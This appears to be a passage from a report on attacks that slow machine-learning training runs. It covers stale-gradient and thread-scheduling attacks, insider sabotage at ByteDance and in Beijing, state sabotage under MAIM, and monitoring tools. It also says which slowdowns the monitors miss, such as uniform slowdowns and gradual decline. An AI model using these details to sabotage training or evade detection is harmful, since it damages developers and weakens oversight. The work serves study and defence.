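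Longer training can't remove some of the error. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that noise and differences between the workers' data both contribute to a floor below which the error cannot fall, and that momentum lowers the part due to noise. Karimireddy and colleagues' formula has no floor because it assumes that all workers have the same kind of data and uses stronger momentum in longer runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives limits on the remaining error and the speed of convergence, and presents methods that reach both. The owner of a run therefore faces a delay if the target error is above the floor, but will never reach a target below it.

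The experiments mostly measured damage to learning rather than delay. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier for 100 epochs on 25 workers. Five workers were hostile in most tests, and 11 were in one. They report test accuracy and say that momentum generally made convergence "faster and better", but they don't report how long training took to reach a target accuracy. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy in their comparison of defences for federated learning, described earlier. All eight of their rules did much worse when participants had different kinds of data, and some failed even without an attacker. The evidence that hostile updates can cause a delay from which training recovers therefore comes mainly from theory.

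### Training without waiting

Asynchronous training avoids waiting for slow workers by applying each update as soon as it arrives. A slow worker's update is stale because the other workers have changed the model since it began, so the run may need more steps.

*The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) studies an attacker who can only decide when each worker runs. In its example, the model has one weight, the best value is 0, and the gradient equals the weight. Two workers each compute a gradient at the starting value, 1. The first makes many updates while the second waits, and then the second applies its old gradient.

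With a learning rate of 0.1, sixty updates by the first worker reduce the weight to 0.002. The stale update then subtracts 0.1, which leaves the weight at −0.098. Without the attack, 22 updates would have brought the weight that close to 0. With it, training took 61 updates, a slow-down factor of about 2.8. If the attacker repeats this with delays of 600 updates, the factor is about 27.

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 makes the stale update nearly harmless, but ordinary learning then takes about ten times as many steps. Alistarh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Without a lower rate, the attacker can slow training in proportion to the longest delay, τ. With a suitably lower rate, the slow-down is at most about √(τn) for n workers. For eight workers and a delay of 800 updates, this reduces the slow-down factor from 800 to about 80.

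Newer theory is more reassuring. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses from 2022 in which convergence speed does not depend on the longest delay. One reason is that very late updates must be rare, because an update can be 800 steps late only if the other workers have made 800 updates in the meantime. The server can also discard late updates. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) cites a proof that dropping gradients beyond a certain delay can give the best possible training time.

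### Delay or damage, depending on the moment

Control over scheduling can also make the model worse. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) considered a model's owner who trains it on a rented server, inside a protected area of the processor. The server's operating system can't read or change the training, but it decides when each thread (a separate worker within the program) may run.

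Training programs often lower the learning rate during a run. In these experiments, it fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A thread that the attacker had held back since early in the run still used the old rate, so its update was 100 times as large as it should have been. A few such updates could undo most or all of the training of a ResNet-18 that had reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also make the model pick one class up to about 40% of the time, compared with 10% normally, by choosing threads whose batches contained many images of that class.

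Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the two halves of the attack separately. They applied the harmful updates directly to a saved model, and used a simpler program to show that an operating system could schedule threads as the attack requires. Stale gradients without the old learning rate had much less effect, and even large numbers of them barely affected a converged model unless the batches favoured one class.

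Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that the loss jumps after a harmful update and then, unless training has diverged, slowly falls again as normal training continues. Their attacker therefore has to apply the update at the very end of training, or the model will recover. The same update in the middle of a run could delay training instead. The researchers measured the lost accuracy and the bias, but not how long recovery takes. They also note that most Byzantine defences assume a limited number of hostile workers, while a hostile operating system can interfere with all of them.

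### Buffers and floods

Semi-asynchronous federated learning is a compromise in which the server collects updates for a fixed time, or until it has a certain number, and then combines them. The server doesn't wait for the slowest devices, and because it combines several updates at once, it can use robust aggregation. But Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, point out that the devices have trained from different versions of the model, so even honest updates disagree more than usual and hostile ones are harder to detect. Their attack got past three common types of defence, and they too measured its effect on accuracy. In an initial comparison with 60 devices, the attack ran from round 100 until training ended at round 150, so the model had no clean rounds in which to recover.

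Asynchronous training also gives the fastest worker too much influence. A hostile worker can skip the calculation and flood the server with updates. In Otsuka and colleagues' tests, five of 25 workers were hostile, and at the highest rate they sent 94% of all updates.

Otsuka and colleagues' method, Throttle, gives repeated updates from the same worker less and less weight. A worker's first update in a round counts 1/n, and its later ones count 1/q, 1/q² and so on, until every worker has reported and a new round begins. With n = 25 workers and q = 2, one worker's total weight in a round stays below 1.04 however many updates it sends. Throttle kept accuracy high under most attacks on a digit classifier, but it reached only about 60% against the reversed-average attack, while two older methods reached 94% and 96%.

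The team also ran one of the few tests that measured speed, though they measured it in gradients rather than hours. With 40 honest workers on a simple fitting problem, three earlier methods for asynchronous training with hostile workers made less progress per gradient than ordinary synchronous training, even after the team replaced the methods' robust aggregation with plain averaging. Throttle made more progress than either synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training, and one worker that paused for 100 times its computing time after each gradient made little difference.

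A silent worker can hold up Throttle in a different way, because a round ends only when every worker has reported. Until then, each new update from the other workers counts for less. With q = 2, a worker's twelfth update has a weight of only about 1/2,000, and learning almost stops until the missing worker reports or the owner removes it.

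## What a delay costs and who would want one

Anyone who deliberately slows a training run takes a risk, so they must have something to gain from the delay. The owner's losses are easier to estimate than the attacker's gain. The owner loses machine time, staff time and the sales the model would have made if it had been finished on time, and may even abandon the project because the delay makes it look harder than it is.

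### Machine time

If a run uses N accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that each cost p dollars an hour, a delay of d days costs

24 × N × p × d

If a company rents 50,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, a 90-day training run costs $2.4 million a day, or $216 million in total. A 10% delay adds nine days and $21.6 million. The hourly price is an assumption, and at $4 the delay would cost twice as much. For a run the size of Reflection AI's Beam, 10% more steps would cost about $500,000 at $2 an hour.

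Companies seldom publish the cost of a single frontier run, but estimates of their total spending give a sense of scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its findings. That is about $109 million a day for all purposes, including answering customers' queries. The $21.6 million delay would equal about five hours of that spending. If a tenth of the total went to one training run, delaying that run by nine days would cost nearly $100 million.

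A company that owns its accelerators pays no extra rent, but it loses the other work the machines could have done in those nine days. That loss may be very small if they would have stood idle, or large if another team was waiting for them.

### Staff time and abandoned projects

The sum above includes the cost of accelerators that sit idle during a delay, but not of the engineers who look for the cause. In the ByteDance case, the intern's former colleagues say their team spent months taking turns looking for the fault, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). One of the projects they say he disrupted used fewer than 100 GPUs. At $2 an hour each, 100 GPUs cost $4,800 a day, slightly less than five engineers at $1,000 a day each. On a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, the same five engineers would add 0.2% to the daily bill.

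Grosse and colleagues describe a worse outcome. A model's owner who trains it for a new task doesn't know how long training should take or how accurate the result should be. If the attacker does only moderate harm, the owner is likely to conclude that the task is harder than expected. The owner may then spend longer on development, release an inferior product or abandon the project.

An attack on a small test run could be enough to make an owner cancel a full training run. Suppose a model would be worth $50 million to its owner and the full run would cost $30 million. The owner first tries a pilot run that should cost $100,000. If an attacker makes the pilot take twice as long, the owner may expect the full run to cost $60 million and cancel it. The attack has wasted only $100,000 of machine time, but the owner has lost a $20 million profit. If the attacker had made the pilot take only 50%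 longer, the owner would have expected a cost of $45 million and gone ahead.

It is hard to know whether this has ever happened. An owner who discovered the tampering could repeat the pilot, and one who didn't would have nothing to report.

### The price of being late

A late model faces cheaper competition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that it falls 13-fold a year, so over d days it falls by

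1 − 13^(−d/365)

This is about 19% over a month and 6% over nine days. The fall is faster just after models first reach a score, at 66% a quarter, or about 30% a month. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

These figures describe the cost of running models, so they do not show that a rival who waits a month can train an equivalent model for 19% less. By the time the delayed company launches, its customers can use a model with the same score elsewhere for less than they could have on the planned launch date.

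Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 6% a month. The posted price of the same model fell by less than 1% a month. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate more text as they reason. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those flagged because models may have seen the answers in training changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points.

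A delay also gives competitors time to improve. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose a company plans to launch a model with a 20-hour horizon, equal to the best on the market. If it launches a month late and the trend continues, the best rival will have a horizon of about 24 hours.

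| Measure | Change in nine days | Change in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of a given score (Roodman and Bye) | −6% | −19% |
| Same, for newly reached scores | −10% | −30% |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | −2% | −6% |
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | −0.2% | −0.8% |
| Time horizon of the best models (Kinniment and colleagues) | +6% | +21% |

These percentages don't give the loss in dollars, which depends on the sales the company would have made. If a new model would bring in $100 million in its first month and less each month after that as rivals cut their prices, a nine-day delay costs the company the first nine days' revenue, or a little under $30 million. Those nine days account for 6% of the model's lifetime revenue if revenue falls at the 13-fold annual rate, and about 2% if it falls at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate.

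The calculation assumes that the rivals' timetable does not change. It also leaves out the cost of serving customers, which the company avoids until launch, and any customers who sign a long contract with a competitor in the meantime. After a nine-day delay, a company with a three-month lead would still launch first, but one with a one-week lead would launch second.

A month's delay may set an AI company back further than it used to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz relays METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with AI research. If so, a company whose next model is late has a weaker model to help with its subsequent research, and part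 of the delay carries over to later models.

### Who profits in business

The obvious beneficiary of a delay is a competitor, and Grosse and colleagues designed their attack with one in mind. One route they suggest is publishing a tampered software library, but this would slow everyone who downloaded it, not only the intended target. Breaking into one company's computers avoids this problem but is harder.

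A company that sabotages a rival also has to share the benefit with its other competitors. If a market has one leader and five followers, a delay to the leader helps all five. The follower that arranged the sabotage takes the entire risk of prosecution and gets perhaps a fifth of the gain. The incentive is strongest when only two companies are in contention and a few weeks will decide which comes first.

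A company that rents out accelerators by the hour would profit more directly, collecting the extra $21.6 million in the earlier example. It would not need to sabotage anything, because neglecting slow machines would have the same effect. But a customer who found that the same job ran 10% faster elsewhere could leave, and a large customer is worth much more than nine days' rent.

A hidden slow-down is poorly suited to extortion, because a blackmailer has to tell the victim about the attack to get paid, and the victim can then look for it.

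### The ByteDance intern

The ByteDance case involved a dispute within a team. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked in ByteDance's advertising technology team. The company said he had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

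ByteDance rejected social media claims that more than 8,000 GPUs had been disrupted and tens of millions of dollars lost. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost $384,000 a day, so losing $20 million in machine time would have taken 52 days with the whole cluster doing no useful work.

An internal notice in November accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). At $2 per GPU-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 1,000 GPUs for about 23 days, though the claim may have included losses other than computing time.

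The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about a sixteenth of the damages it had asked for. The court also ordered the intern to forfeit his pay, according to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026). The award was for breach of contract, so it is not a reliable measure of what the delay cost.

The intern gives a different motive from the one in the company's notice. He says another intern kept stopping colleagues' programs and managers did nothing about it, so he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. On this account, the delay was retaliation against one person.

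His former colleagues say that he disguised the interference as hardware trouble and kept it up from March to July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that their evidence does not fit his explanation. The first project they say he attacked had fewer than 100 GPUs, which made it too small to be the target of a protest against someone monopolising a thousand. The alleged methods also kept GPUs busy with useless work, so they would not have freed any for others. Huxiu acknowledges that it relies mainly on the colleagues' account and that he had not responded to the detailed allegations.

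凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of three people who had signed the colleagues' account. Two were joint first authors on Goku, a video generation project that the account says was disrupted. This makes it more likely that the witnesses were there, but it does not establish what the intern did. The company's notice describes interference over two months, compared with the ten days the intern admits to and the nearly five months his colleagues allege.

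Whichever version is correct, the intern needed no commercial or political backer. He already had access to the team's systems, and a quarrel over computing resources gave him enough of a motive. His penalty has so far been modest compared with his later success. Two years after his dismissal, his new company raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million.

### Delay as a side effect of theft

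People who steal computing time also slow down its rightful users, usually without wanting to. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had broken into exposed servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, and used some to mine cryptocurrency. Mining makes money only while the theft continues, so these attackers had good reason to avoid delays the owners would notice.

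Even a small theft of machine time can be very wasteful in a synchronous run, so a thief who understood this would take an idle machine instead. Suppose a thief uses 10% of one accelerator's time in the 50,000-accelerator run, and computation takes up all of each step. At $2 an hour, the thief gets machine time worth $4.80 a day. But all the other accelerators wait for the slow one, so the run does 10% less work, which costs the owner $240,000 a day.

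In a Beijing criminal case, an engineer who wanted resources for private work stopped all of another department's research projects. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as the city's first over damage to AI models. In September 2024, the engineer logged in to a cluster that his department had lost permission to use, entered a command to delete the other department's files, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's staff traced it to his computer, and it affected about 89 terabytes of models and training data.

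The engineer claimed he had deleted the files by mistake. According to another report on Sina, prosecutors used messages on his phone to show that he had long been using company resources for private work. He wanted the company's computing power for outside jobs and to train his own models. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, or roughly $28,000 at the exchange rate in the ByteDance claim. The damages covered the staff and computing time needed for repairs, so they are a poor guide to what the department lost by finishing its research later.

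### Sabotage between states

A government might want to delay a rival's AI project mainly for security rather than commercial reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers will try to stop any one of them from building an AI system that could give it lasting dominance. Each could threaten to sabotage such a project, and the threat would discourage all of them from attempting it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists.

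A state might start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this order of escalation clear to one another so that a minor act of sabotage doesn't start a war. They also propose building data centres away from cities and allowing some form of inspection, so that a state can show it isn't attempting what its rivals fear.

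Slow-down attacks belong near the bottom of the escalation ladder. They are awkward to use as a deterrent because deterrence depends on the other side knowing about the threat. A government that secretly slows a training run gains some time, but it doesn't deter the victim if the victim blames faulty hardware. Revealing the attack would make the threat clear, but it would also let the victim repair the damage. The government could instead announce in general terms that it can carry out such attacks, but its rival would have to take its word for it.

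The delay also has to be long enough to matter. A country that expects to finish three months ahead of its rival has little reason to fear losing nine days. To cancel a three-month lead by slowing a 90-day run, the rival would need a slow-down factor of about 2, and the owner would have to tolerate the slow-down for the whole run.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that states can't see one another's progress clearly and can't be confident that sabotage would succeed. Simple arithmetic shows why reliability is important. Suppose a project costs c and would be worth V if it succeeded, and sabotage would stop it with probability p. The state still gains on average by going ahead if

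(1 − p) × V > c

If success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to remove the incentive to try. Sabotage is therefore less likely to deter governments the more valuable they believe such a system to be.

A supporter can answer that p refers to the whole ladder, including physical attacks, and that a state can strike again if the project recovers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not require perfect information about a rival. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and thousands of employees know something about what happens inside. This is a reasonable argument that a state can detect a rival's project, but a less convincing one that it can tell which training run is dangerous, since the same machines can train an ordinary commercial model.

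The other major objection is that sabotage could lead to escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Sabotage is useful only before the rival succeeds, so a worried government has to act early, on incomplete evidence, against a country that may not have done anything yet. The victim might treat a damaged data centre as an act of war, or blame sabotage for an ordinary breakdown and retaliate. Supporters reply that states will be tempted to interfere with one another's projects in any case, and that agreed limits would be safer than improvisation. Covert slowing is probably among the less dangerous options because the victim may never notice it, which also makes it a poor deterrent.

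### Why choose delay?

An attacker who can alter a training run can often gain more by doing something other than delaying it. The model in the 90-day example costs $216 million to train. A competitor who copied its weights could save up to that amount, while a 10% delay would cost the owner $21.6 million and give the competitor only time. A spy might prefer a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. A backdoor could remain useful for as long as the model was in service, while the benefit of a delay may disappear within weeks.

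These alternatives need different kinds of access, however. To steal a large model, an attacker has to find its weights and move a very large file out of the company without being stopped. Someone who can only stop jobs or put heavy load on a shared disk can't do that, but can still cause a delay. Theft also doesn't delay the victim, so a government that wants to stay ahead might copy a rival's model and then slow the rival's next run.

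The comparison with theft may not matter to an angry insider. The ByteDance intern said he wanted to stop a colleague's work and had no use for the model.

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately slowed a large training run by a modest amount. Accounts of what happened at ByteDance conflict, and the company says its main models were unaffected. The Beijing engineer destroyed files, a much cruder act than slowing a run. Researchers have shown that some delays are technically possible by attacking starting weights and training data in the laboratory, but they did so on their own models.

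The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a victim may mistake one for a fault or keep quiet to avoid alarming customers. But the possibility of hidden attacks isn't evidence that they happen either, since undiscovered attacks and attacks that never took place leave the same public record. For now, the best-supported motive is a grudge held by someone who already has login access.

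## Can a slowed run be told from a normal one?

The ByteDance intern's former colleagues say they spent months looking for a fault. They knew their training jobs were going wrong, but not where the trouble came from or that a person was behind it. Detecting a delay, finding its source and proving that somebody caused it on purpose are separate problems, and a tool that solves one may not help with the others. A delay is much easier to detect when the attacker has raised the time per step (t) or the time lost to stops (D) than when the attacker has raised the number of steps the model needs (K).

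### Speed and lost time

Engineers usually judge the speed of a training program by its model FLOPs utilisation. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. The measure compares the arithmetic the model needs with the most that the hardware could do:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second)

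By a common estimate, training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes six operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 420 billion operations per token. If 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together process a million tokens a second, their utilisation is 42%. An attack that made every step 10% longer would lower it to about 38%.

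Useless work doesn't count towards this figure. Sabotage that keeps GPUs busy without advancing the training, as the intern's methods allegedly did, would lower utilisation even if a simple measure of how busy each GPU was looked normal. Normal utilisation varies with the model, the hardware and how engineers divide the work, so an owner needs to compare against a run of the same program on machines they trust.

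For stops, the usual measure is the ratio of productive time to total time, known as the effective training time ratio:

ratio = (K × t) / T

The ratio of productive time to total time falls when a saboteur stops the job, but slowing the steps raises it. If every productive step of Beam's run had taken 10% longer and the stops had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen from 77% to 79%. An owner therefore needs to measure how fast the steps run as well as the ratio.

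### Simulating a run without stragglers

ByteDance can estimate how much time stragglers add to a job without rerunning it. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which compares each job with a simulated version of itself.

In about a tenth of the training steps, ByteDance's software records when each operation starts and ends. These operations include computing on one piece of a batch, passing results between pipeline stages and combining gradients. For communication, the team excludes the time spent waiting for other GPUs, because otherwise one late GPU would make every transfer look slow.

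The team then replaces the recorded times for each type of operation with one typical time. For computation they use the average, because most of the differences came from an uneven division of work, and averaging has the same effect as sharing the work out equally. For communication they use the median, since a few faulty transfers took so long that they would distort an average. A program then replays the job with the typical times, starting each operation as soon as the ones it depends on have finished. The straggler slow-down ratio is

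R = T / T(ideal)

where T comes from a replay with the recorded times and T(ideal) from a replay with the typical ones.

Suppose four GPUs take 10, 10, 10 and 14 seconds to compute and then exchange gradients for one second. The step takes 15 seconds. If every GPU took the average computing time of 11 seconds, the step would take 12, so R = 15/12 = 1.25. To check whether the fourth GPU caused the delay, the program restores that GPU's recorded time and leaves the others at 11. The step takes 15 seconds again, so the fourth GPU accounts for the whole delay.

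If all four GPUs took 14 seconds, however, the typical time would also be 14 and R would be 1. The method therefore misses an attack that slows every machine equally, such as tampering with a library. Utilisation would reveal the attack if the owner had a reference from before the tampering.

### What slowed ByteDance's jobs

Lin and colleagues analysed 3,079 jobs that trained language models on at least 128 GPUs between January and May 2024. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time. Within a slowed job, most steps were slow by about the same amount, which suggests lasting causes rather than brief disturbances.

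Faulty machines caused few of the slowdowns. The slowest 3% of GPUs accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, or about 22 jobs in five months. Those jobs were slowed by a factor of 3.04 on average, compared with 1.28 for slowed jobs in general.

A more common cause was the last pipeline stage, which does an extra calculation to produce the model's predictions. It accounted for at least half the delay in 39.3% of jobs. Differences in the length of training texts affected 21.4% of jobs. The work of relating the tokens in a text to one another grows with the square of its length, so one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, and the GPU that receives the long text finishes last. Jobs also slowed down because the Python training programs paused at different moments on different machines to clear unused memory.

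Given these results, a modest delay is poor evidence of an attack. An owner who investigated every job that ran 10% slow would have checked more than two in five jobs and mostly found unevenly divided layers or texts. A single slow machine was rare enough to deserve a closer look. Sabotage that resembled a common configuration mistake would be much harder to pick out.

The team tested the method by running extra calculations on one GPU, as someone stealing computing time might. Three levels of extra load slowed the job by factors of 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulation's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98. These estimates are accurate enough to detect a substantial slow-down but not to measure one of 3%.

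The study also covers only 38.2% of jobs, which account for 56.4% of GPU time. Lin and colleagues discarded jobs that restarted more than 15 times, had unusable records, or had a replay that differed from the real timing by more than 5%. Some replays matched poorly because data loaded slowly from shared storage, a delay the software does not record. Some of the discarded jobs may therefore have suffered the kind of delay that another user of the cluster could cause.

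ByteDance has since built part of this analysis into a monitor called SMon, which shows how slow each worker is on a coloured grid. A faulty machine, an overloaded last stage and uneven text lengths each produce a different pattern. In its first month, SMon helped engineers find three cases of faulty machines and two of unevenly divided work.

### Tracing a delay through the network

Deng and colleagues explain that ByteDance's Mycroft system can detect trouble by watching at most ten GPUs, even in a job with tens of thousands, because a delay on one GPU soon spreads to the whole job. Mycroft checks these GPUs every ten seconds and raises an alarm if no exchange has finished, if the transfer speed has halved or if the time between exchanges has doubled.

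Mycroft then looks for the source by comparing recent records from all the GPUs in the affected group. Each record counts the pieces of data that a GPU has prepared, sent and had confirmed as delivered. Suppose most GPUs have sent 40 pieces. If one has prepared 40 but sent only 25, the cause is probably its network connection or a receiver that isn't ready. If it has prepared only 25 and all of them have arrived, the GPU itself is probably slow. When exchanges are slow but still finishing, Mycroft checks for a GPU that regularly starts or ends more than a second after the others.

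In ByteDance's clusters, Mycroft detected 90% of stalls within 15 seconds. After an alarm, it identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in about 60% of cases, and within a minute in all of them. On a test system of 32 GPUs, its monitoring lengthened each step by about 0.3%, from 1,116 to 1,119 milliseconds.

These times apply to stalls and severe slow-downs. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half the normal speed because a fall to 80% can have an innocent cause, so an attack that made steps 10% longer would not trigger an alarm. Mycroft also updates its record of normal speed whenever it finds nothing wrong, so a gradual enough decline might never count as a halving. The researchers also do not know how many of its alarms are false, because they could not establish the true cause of every anomaly in production.

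Recording the exchanges and studying them afterwards is slower but gives more detail. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that loads records from Nvidia's communication library into a database. Collecting the records slows training by less than 2%. The largest set, from a job on 2,048 GPUs, took 56 seconds to load, and each standard query then took under 0.3 seconds. NIXT does not raise alarms, so it has no detection time to compare with Mycroft's.

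In a test, Jia and colleagues ran the same job on 16 GPUs three times, twice on a group of machines that included one they knew to be slow. In those two runs, the average speed of the main type of exchange fell to 31% and 25% of its healthy level. Breaking the records down by GPU showed which machines were involved, but not whether the cause was heat, a bad cable or something else. The comparison also required a healthy run of the same job.

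Real training is noisier than a laboratory test. Jia and colleagues found that the speed of the same exchange varied two to five times as much during training as when nothing else was running. An owner can average over hundreds of thousands of exchanges to detect a small, lasting change in speed, but a single slow exchange is weak evidence of one.

### Is the model learning at its usual pace?

None of these tools detects an attack that raises K. The direct test is to measure time to target, which an owner can do by choosing several loss values in advance and noting the step at which the run reaches each. If a reference run passed a loss of 2.5 at step 10,000 and the new run passes it at step 10,300, K has risen by 3% so far. The reference run has to use the same model, data and settings, and the largest runs seldom have such a reference.

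Companies normally set alarms on the loss to catch sudden jumps, but a model that learns too slowly may never cause one. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a system that returns to an earlier checkpoint when the loss jumps. The system is designed to ignore a loss that is high but stable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a later family of models, describes a similar check that flags losses far above a running median.

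A flattening loss curve does not prove an attack. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the loss of ordinary language models typically falls quickly at first, and that this decline slows abruptly early in training.

A small pilot model can sometimes serve as the missing reference. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Models from 300 million to 3.9 billion weights followed nearly the same curve, provided they had the same amount of data per weight, the same learning-rate schedule and an optimiser that averaged over the same fraction of the run.

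This comparison helped the team find when a fault began in a model with 1.8 billion weights. The model's loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but it had begun to diverge from the loss of a 500-million-weight model at about 60%, when the job restarted on a new set of machines. By testing different batch sizes, the team traced the problem to a numerical error in one part of the program. They fixed it and resumed training from a point before the divergence.

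The method works less well against an attack that has been present from the start. While a run is under way, nobody knows its final loss, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best fits the run to the pilot's curve between 25% and 50% of training. An attack that raised the loss by almost the same percentage throughout would change the divisor, and the curves would still match. In the earlier example of a loss with a floor of 1.70, a constant slow-down of 10% raises the loss by slightly less than 0.1% at nearly every point.

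False alarms are possible too. Some of the larger models drifted away from the pilot late in training because they had improved unusually fast on their training data. Their loss on other text was still as expected.

### Forecasting the loss

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small runs, that predict the loss of a larger one. An owner can treat a loss above the forecast as a warning. The forecasts can be very accurate. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from the open research project Marin, reports that a forecast published in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 300 times the computation. *ArchSpace* (2026) predicted the losses of its larger runs to within 0.5%, with an average error of 0.32%.

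A small error in the loss can hide a large delay, however. Using the earlier formula, with a floor F of 1.70 and a final loss of 2.00, an attack that raises the loss by an amount e has a slow-down factor of

S = (1 + e/0.30)^(1/α)

where α is the exponent that governs how quickly the loss falls with more computation. The table gives the slow-down that would raise the loss by as much as each forecast missed.

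| Error in the forecast loss | Slow-down factor if α = 0.05 | Slow-down factor if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| 0.32% | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| 0.5% | 1.93 | 1.24 |

The floor and the exponents are illustrative, but in each case an excellent forecast of the loss gives only a rough forecast of K.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that forecasts also get worse as the new run gets larger relative to the pilots. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that the standard margins of error are too narrow in this situation. An owner who trusted those margins would get more false alarms than expected.

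Using the early part of the run itself can improve the forecast. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) did this for a Marin model with about 535 billion weights. On 25 August 2026, they committed to a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Over the next 14 checkpoints, its average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own scaling law, and every checkpoint fell within the forecast's 90% range. Without the first 3.84%, their method's error rose to 0.0788.

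This improvement could hide an attack that was already slowing the run during its first 3.84%, because the forecast would use the slower pace as its baseline. A forecast from separate runs avoids this problem but is less accurate.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) offers a more direct way to estimate K, the number of updates needed to reach a target loss. Its method predicts loss from model size, batch size and the number of updates. An owner could fix the first two, solve for K, and compare it with the actual number of updates.

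Even complete failures are difficult to predict from the training record. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 that stayed healthy. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures in advance. Large language models that also read the run's settings and code caught 36%.

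At those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 were under attack and a monitor detected attacks as well as the best monitor detected failures. It would raise about four correct alarms and 198 false ones.

### Gradients and activations

The loss is one number per step, but the owner can also measure many quantities inside the model. The most common is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. A hostile worker who sends small reversed updates shrinks the average gradient, so the norm should be lower than expected. To notice this, the owner needs to know what norm to expect, and the norm changes over a normal run. Li and Liu's method predicted its general path from other runs but not its individual spikes. The *K2-Horizon* team examined whether the norm can be used to predict sudden jumps in the loss, which is a different question from whether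 it reveals slow learning.

Activation statistics, which describe the outputs of neurons, may be better suited to detecting particular attacks. Before training begins, an owner could count the neurons that output zero for every example in a sample. Rearranged starting weights of the kind Grosse and colleagues used would produce many more of these neurons than random weights do. An attack that groups similar examples into the same batch should make the loss vary more from batch to batch than random sampling would.

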